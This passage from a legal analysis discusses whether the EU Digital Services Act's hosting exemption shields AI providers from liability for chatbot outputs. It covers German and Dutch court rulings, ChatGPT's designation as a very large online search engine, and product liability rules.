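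However, the disagreement does not extend to the hosting exemption. The perfume company argued that Google played an "active role", pointing out that Google trains the AI, chooses which pages to index, and places the answer at the top of the page. The court did not apply the active role test because it had found no infringement, so Google had no liability that the exemption could have protected it from. The company had also made clear that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after learning of other people's infringements, so the judgment does not settle what Google must do after a complaint.

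A court could agree with the Berlin court about trade marks and with the Munich court about Article 6. In *Google France*, the CJEU held that Google did not itself use the trade marks that advertisers had chosen as keywords, but left open whether Google was neutral enough to qualify for the hosting exemption.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach because it considers it closer to the traditional distinction between content providers and intermediaries. It worries that companies will block too much if courts treat every generated answer as the provider's own statement. The worry is reasonable, but a rule requiring review only after a complaint would address much of it. The Berlin court's view of steering would also be hard to transfer to Article 6. The CJEU ruled on algorithmic control in *Coyote System* two weeks later, and after that ruling, arguing that AI answers follow patterns rather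 than individual decisions would be a poor defence.

### Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm

Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for their AI systems' output, and cites the Munich ruling and three others. Vetrugno does not discuss the Berlin ruling, which does not fit this pattern. The three rulings cited alongside Munich mostly support Vetrugno's view, but they have little to do with the hosting exemption.

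In September 2025, the campaign organisation Campact obtained a preliminary injunction from the Regional Court of Hamburg against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Grok's account on the social network X had falsely claimed that taxpayers fund Campact, which is funded by private donations, according to heise's *LG Hamburg*. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that xAI was liable because it ran the account and had adopted the statement by presenting it there. The court thought users would not discount a claim just because a chatbot made it, especially as Grok had described its statements as based on facts. Hogan Lovells reports no argument about the hosting exemption. One would have been difficult to make, since X hosted the post and xAI was the user who published it.

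A Frankfurt court had considered AI overviews under competition law earlier that month. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court accepted that a false overview could in principle unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the claim because this overview was not false. PPC Land does not report that the court discussed the hosting exemption, which Google would not have needed.

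The Hamm case of 12 May 2026 concerned a chatbot on the website of a cosmetic medicine practice. The chatbot told people that the practice's two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not, and a consumer association sued. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the practice's company denied responsibility for the chatbot's statements, but does not mention the company invoking the hosting exemption. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company responsible under unfair competition law. The company would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct information.

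The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may get its first chance to rule on false chatbot statements. But the defendant is a business that put a chatbot on its website, not a company that offers an AI model to the public. A ruling might decide whose statement a chatbot's answer counts as without addressing Article 6.

### Providers that blame the user

AI companies also argue that the user who wrote the prompt should be responsible for the output. In a copyright case in November 2025, the Munich court held OpenAI, not ChatGPT's users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts.

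In the AI music case before LG München I (2026), the prompts supplied much more of the output. Staff and lawyers of a music rights society entered the lyrics, title and style of songs such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool" into the music generator Suno, without specifying a melody or harmony. They entered one prompt 176 times. On 31 July 2026, the court nevertheless prohibited Suno's operator from reproducing adaptations like those Suno had generated.

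The court also held the operator liable for damages on four of the six songs, going back to July 2023, although the society did not send its warning letter until January 2025. An exempt host would not normally owe damages for the time before it knew of the infringement, so the outcome suggests that the exemption did not protect the outputs, even though users had typed in the words.

A Dutch court rejected the same excuse in a case about sexual images. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) describes how X let users edit pictures on the platform with Grok in late 2025. Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online abuse, asked for an urgent ban. On 26 March 2026, the court prohibited Grok and X from generating and spreading child sexual abuse material and images that undress people (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). The ban covers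 images of people who live in the Netherlands and images made or spread there.

xAI had argued that liability lay with the users who wrote the prompts. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, the court replied that xAI was the right company to prevent such images because it was an internet intermediary with control over Grok's functions. It did not matter whether xAI was itself liable alongside the users.

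The Amsterdam court's reasoning differs from that of the court in Munich, where Google lost because it was more than an intermediary. The Amsterdam court could call xAI an intermediary and still impose the ban, because Offlimits wanted an order to stop, which the hosting exemption allows. The court also found that xAI and X's European company were controllers of the personal data in the images. After *Russmedia*, the exemption would not have freed them from a controller's duties.

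## ChatGPT's designation as a search engine and proposals to extend the exemption

The courts in these cases looked at particular outputs, whereas the European Commission, which supervises the largest online services under the DSA, had to classify a whole product. On 31 August 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. This made ChatGPT the first chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. The decision gives OpenAI new duties but does not settle whether the hosting exemption covers what ChatGPT writes.

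### The numbers and the duties

The strictest tier is for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission lists ChatGPT at 159.1 million, above Microsoft's Bing (119 million) but far below Google Search (364 million). OpenAI supplied the ChatGPT figure, which covers the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives a higher figure of 185.6 million for the six months to September. Both figures count only people who used ChatGPT's web search.

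OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess the risks its service poses to minors, elections, fundamental rights and users' mental health, among other things, and take steps to reduce them. Slaughter and May (2026) note that OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and publish a repository of the advertisements it shows, which began running in Europe in August. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global revenue.

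The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) lists removing illegal content among the additional obligations. This is a little misleading, because the new duty is to assess and reduce the risk that the service spreads illegal content. That duty does not require removing each illegal item, let alone compensating the person it harms.

### Web search and conversation

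People use ChatGPT for many things that involve no web search. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* repeats Politico's example that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and was worried about emotional dependency and addictive design.

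The Commission's brief explanation leaves unclear whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT or only its search function. The Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* points out that the designation refers simply to ChatGPT, although the user count that triggered it was for search alone. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) compares ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging service.

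However, they think the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" that a designated company must include in its risk assessment under Article 34 DSA. The Commission likewise expects to have investigative powers over "any related system".

The wide reading seems more workable, at least for conversations that mix search with other answers. ChatGPT starts searches automatically, so a user who asks about the candidates and then about whom to choose may not notice when it has stopped searching. It is harder to apply the wide reading to a months-long conversation with a lonely teenager that never involves a web search. The full decision might clarify this, but the Commission had not published it when The Next Web wrote about the designation that week.

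### Which exemption search engines have

The DSA puts its liability exemptions and its regulatory duties in different chapters. According to recital 41, the duties are independent of liability, which needs a separate assessment. Whether OpenAI passes an audit or produces a good risk assessment therefore does not determine whether it owes damages to the bookseller Jonas Pell.

A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that the designation gives ChatGPT some protection from liability. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service, and it lists only three kinds of intermediary service: mere conduit (carrying data over a network), caching (keeping temporary copies to speed up transmission) and hosting. Each has its own liability exemption. On this argument, if ChatGPT is a search engine, it must belong to one of the three kinds and qualify for that kind's exemption.

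The DSA does not say which category of service search engines belong to. Lorente and Gardhouse recount that the Council, which represents the member states, had wanted to list search engines separately and give them the caching exemption, but the final text does neither. They infer that search engines belong in an existing category, and they choose hosting because search engines store queries to personalise results and several provisions treat search engines and platforms together.

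The inference is plausible but not strong. Legislators also drop proposals they cannot agree on, and under recital 29 services are classified case by case according to their technical functions. Imposing the same duties on search engines and platforms does not show that both store information at a user's request.

The choice of category may not matter much for generated answers. A provider loses the caching exemption if it modifies the information, which an AI summary does by design. The hosting exemption would not cover the outputs, which even Lorente and Gardhouse place outside the definition of hosting. Similarly, a newspaper that hosts readers' comments on its website is not exempt for its own articles.

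### Whether a chatbot is a search engine at all

The arguments for the designation are fairly good. Under Article 3(j) DSA, a search engine lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) relies on the second phrase to argue that a service that writes up what it finds is still a search engine. It also treats publishers' loss of visitors to AI summaries as evidence for this interpretation. This is less convincing, because designation depends on the type of service and its number of users, and the Commission does not have to show harm first.

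Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act supports Lorente and Gardhouse's main point. It states that AI systems may be used to provide search engines, and gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results with its existing knowledge in "a single output". But the recital applies only "to the extent that" the chatbot performs such searches, so it doesn't support including a chatbot that answers without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse would include one anyway, on the ground that training stores knowledge in a way that resembles an index. This stretches the definition of a search engine quite far, because a model that has learned from many websites is not searching them when it answers.

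The recital concerns only classification. Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves the DSA's liability rules for intermediaries unaffected, so neither companies nor claimants can use the AI Act to change who is exempt under the DSA.

### Would a "platform" label have protected OpenAI?

The Next Web's headline made the stronger claim that calling ChatGPT a platform "would have handed OpenAI a liability shield". According to the article, the safe harbour covers what users upload to platforms, so the label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material.

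A company has the hosting exemption for the content it hosts, whether or not the Commission has designated its service. An online platform is a hosting service that also disseminates users' information to the public, so even a tiny web forum has the exemption. A designated platform does not have it for statements posted by its own staff, and eBay could lose it for listings whose presentation it had helped to improve. A court would therefore have to apply Article 6 to each item of content.

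The Commission could also have called ChatGPT a platform without addressing who writes its answers. Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform because users can publish custom GPTs in a public catalogue. They think ordinary chats fall outside the platform definition, since nobody else sees them unless the user shares a link. OpenAI already treats part of its business as a hosting service. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the GPT catalogue and a developer forum alongside ChatGPT, and describes how the company handles notices of illegal content under Article 16, a procedure that the DSA requires only of hosts.

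The headline would have been more accurate if the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a platform on the ground that users provide its answers. Article 82 DSA forbids national courts to contradict a Commission decision on the same matter, and OpenAI would have cited that reasoning in those courts. But there is no sign that the Commission considered this reasoning.

### Grok on X

The rules that apply to a model can depend on where a company puts it. PPC Land reports that the Commission opened an investigation into xAI's chatbot Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026, seven months before it designated ChatGPT. The Commission did not have to decide what kind of service Grok was, because X was already a very large online platform and had to assess the risks of its features, including Grok.

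Bassini and Palumbo, writing on Verfassungsblog in April, called this an asymmetry, because the Commission could act against a platform that embeds a model but perhaps not against the same model offered separately. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source confirmed the asymmetry, saying "the conclusion would have been different" if ChatGPT had been built into a social network. The designation has narrowed the asymmetry for ChatGPT, but it remains for a standalone chatbot that has fewer users or does not search the web.

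When a platform embeds a model, the platform's regulatory duties extend to that model, but the model's answers do not become users' posts. If Grok publishes a false claim about Pell on X, X stores a post generated by an affiliated company's model. A claimant might even argue that X has no exemption for the post, because the Article 6 exemption does not cover content from users who act under the provider's authority or control. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on how X and xAI are organised.

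### Trading duties for an exemption

Bassini and Palumbo want to go further than the Commission has. Under their "stick-and-carrot" proposal, providers of generative AI would take on the DSA's risk duties and a complaints procedure, and in return would get liability protection like a host's. They argue for this mainly on practical grounds, and admit that the DSA may not be "a very well-fitting dress" for these services and that it is disputable whether generated content comes from a third party.

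They think the AI Act leaves a gap that the DSA's duties could fill. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to a general-purpose model before anyone builds it into a product. A developer can test how the model responds to prompts about suicide and train it to respond better. But some safeguards belong in the chatbot built on the model, such as showing a warning, ending the conversation or contacting the emergency services, and a rule about models does not necessarily require them.

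Some supporters of the exemption argue that a provider should not be strictly liable for text generated by a black-box system. They add that a lighter regime would help Europe compete and would especially benefit small and medium-sized companies.

The argument about strict liability is weaker than it is made out to be, because the national law that applies without the exemption often requires fault for damages. The proposal to trade the exemption for regulatory duties also looks different since ChatGPT's designation in August, which subjected OpenAI to systemic risk duties without the exemption having to be offered in return. Small companies, by contrast, would gain the exemption without those duties, which apply only to very large services. They would have to handle complaints, but a legislature could require that without exempting anyone.

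The case against extending the exemption is that neutrality justified it, and an AI provider is not neutral towards answers from a system it designed. The provider also decides when the product is safe enough to release, and earns money from it. It can do more than anyone else to reduce false answers, and it can spread the cost of the remaining mistakes over its customers. Under a hosting-style exemption, the victim of an invented claim would often bear that cost alone because, as the Munich court noted, there might be nobody else to sue.

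This seems the stronger argument, at least when a model invents a claim. A duty to act on complaints, with a defence for companies that took adequate precautions, could address much of Grünecker's worry about excessive blocking without treating the model's answers as someone else's content.

### Liability without the exemption

Without the exemption, a provider mainly faces claims under national tort law, and it is hard for an outsider to prove that an AI company was at fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and by presuming in some cases that the company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

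The new Product Liability Directive (2024) does not require fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect in the software causes harm, the manufacturer must compensate people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover property or data used only for professional purposes, or harm to reputation, so it would not help Pell unless the false claim had made him ill.

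The directive could matter more to a user whom a chatbot encouraged to stop taking medication. Even then, the provider could argue that information is not a product under recital 13. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a reader was hurt after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. The CJEU held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company would argue that a bad answer is also information, and the injured user would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it. The user's argument is more persuasive if a safeguard failed over a long conversation than if the chatbot got one fact wrong.
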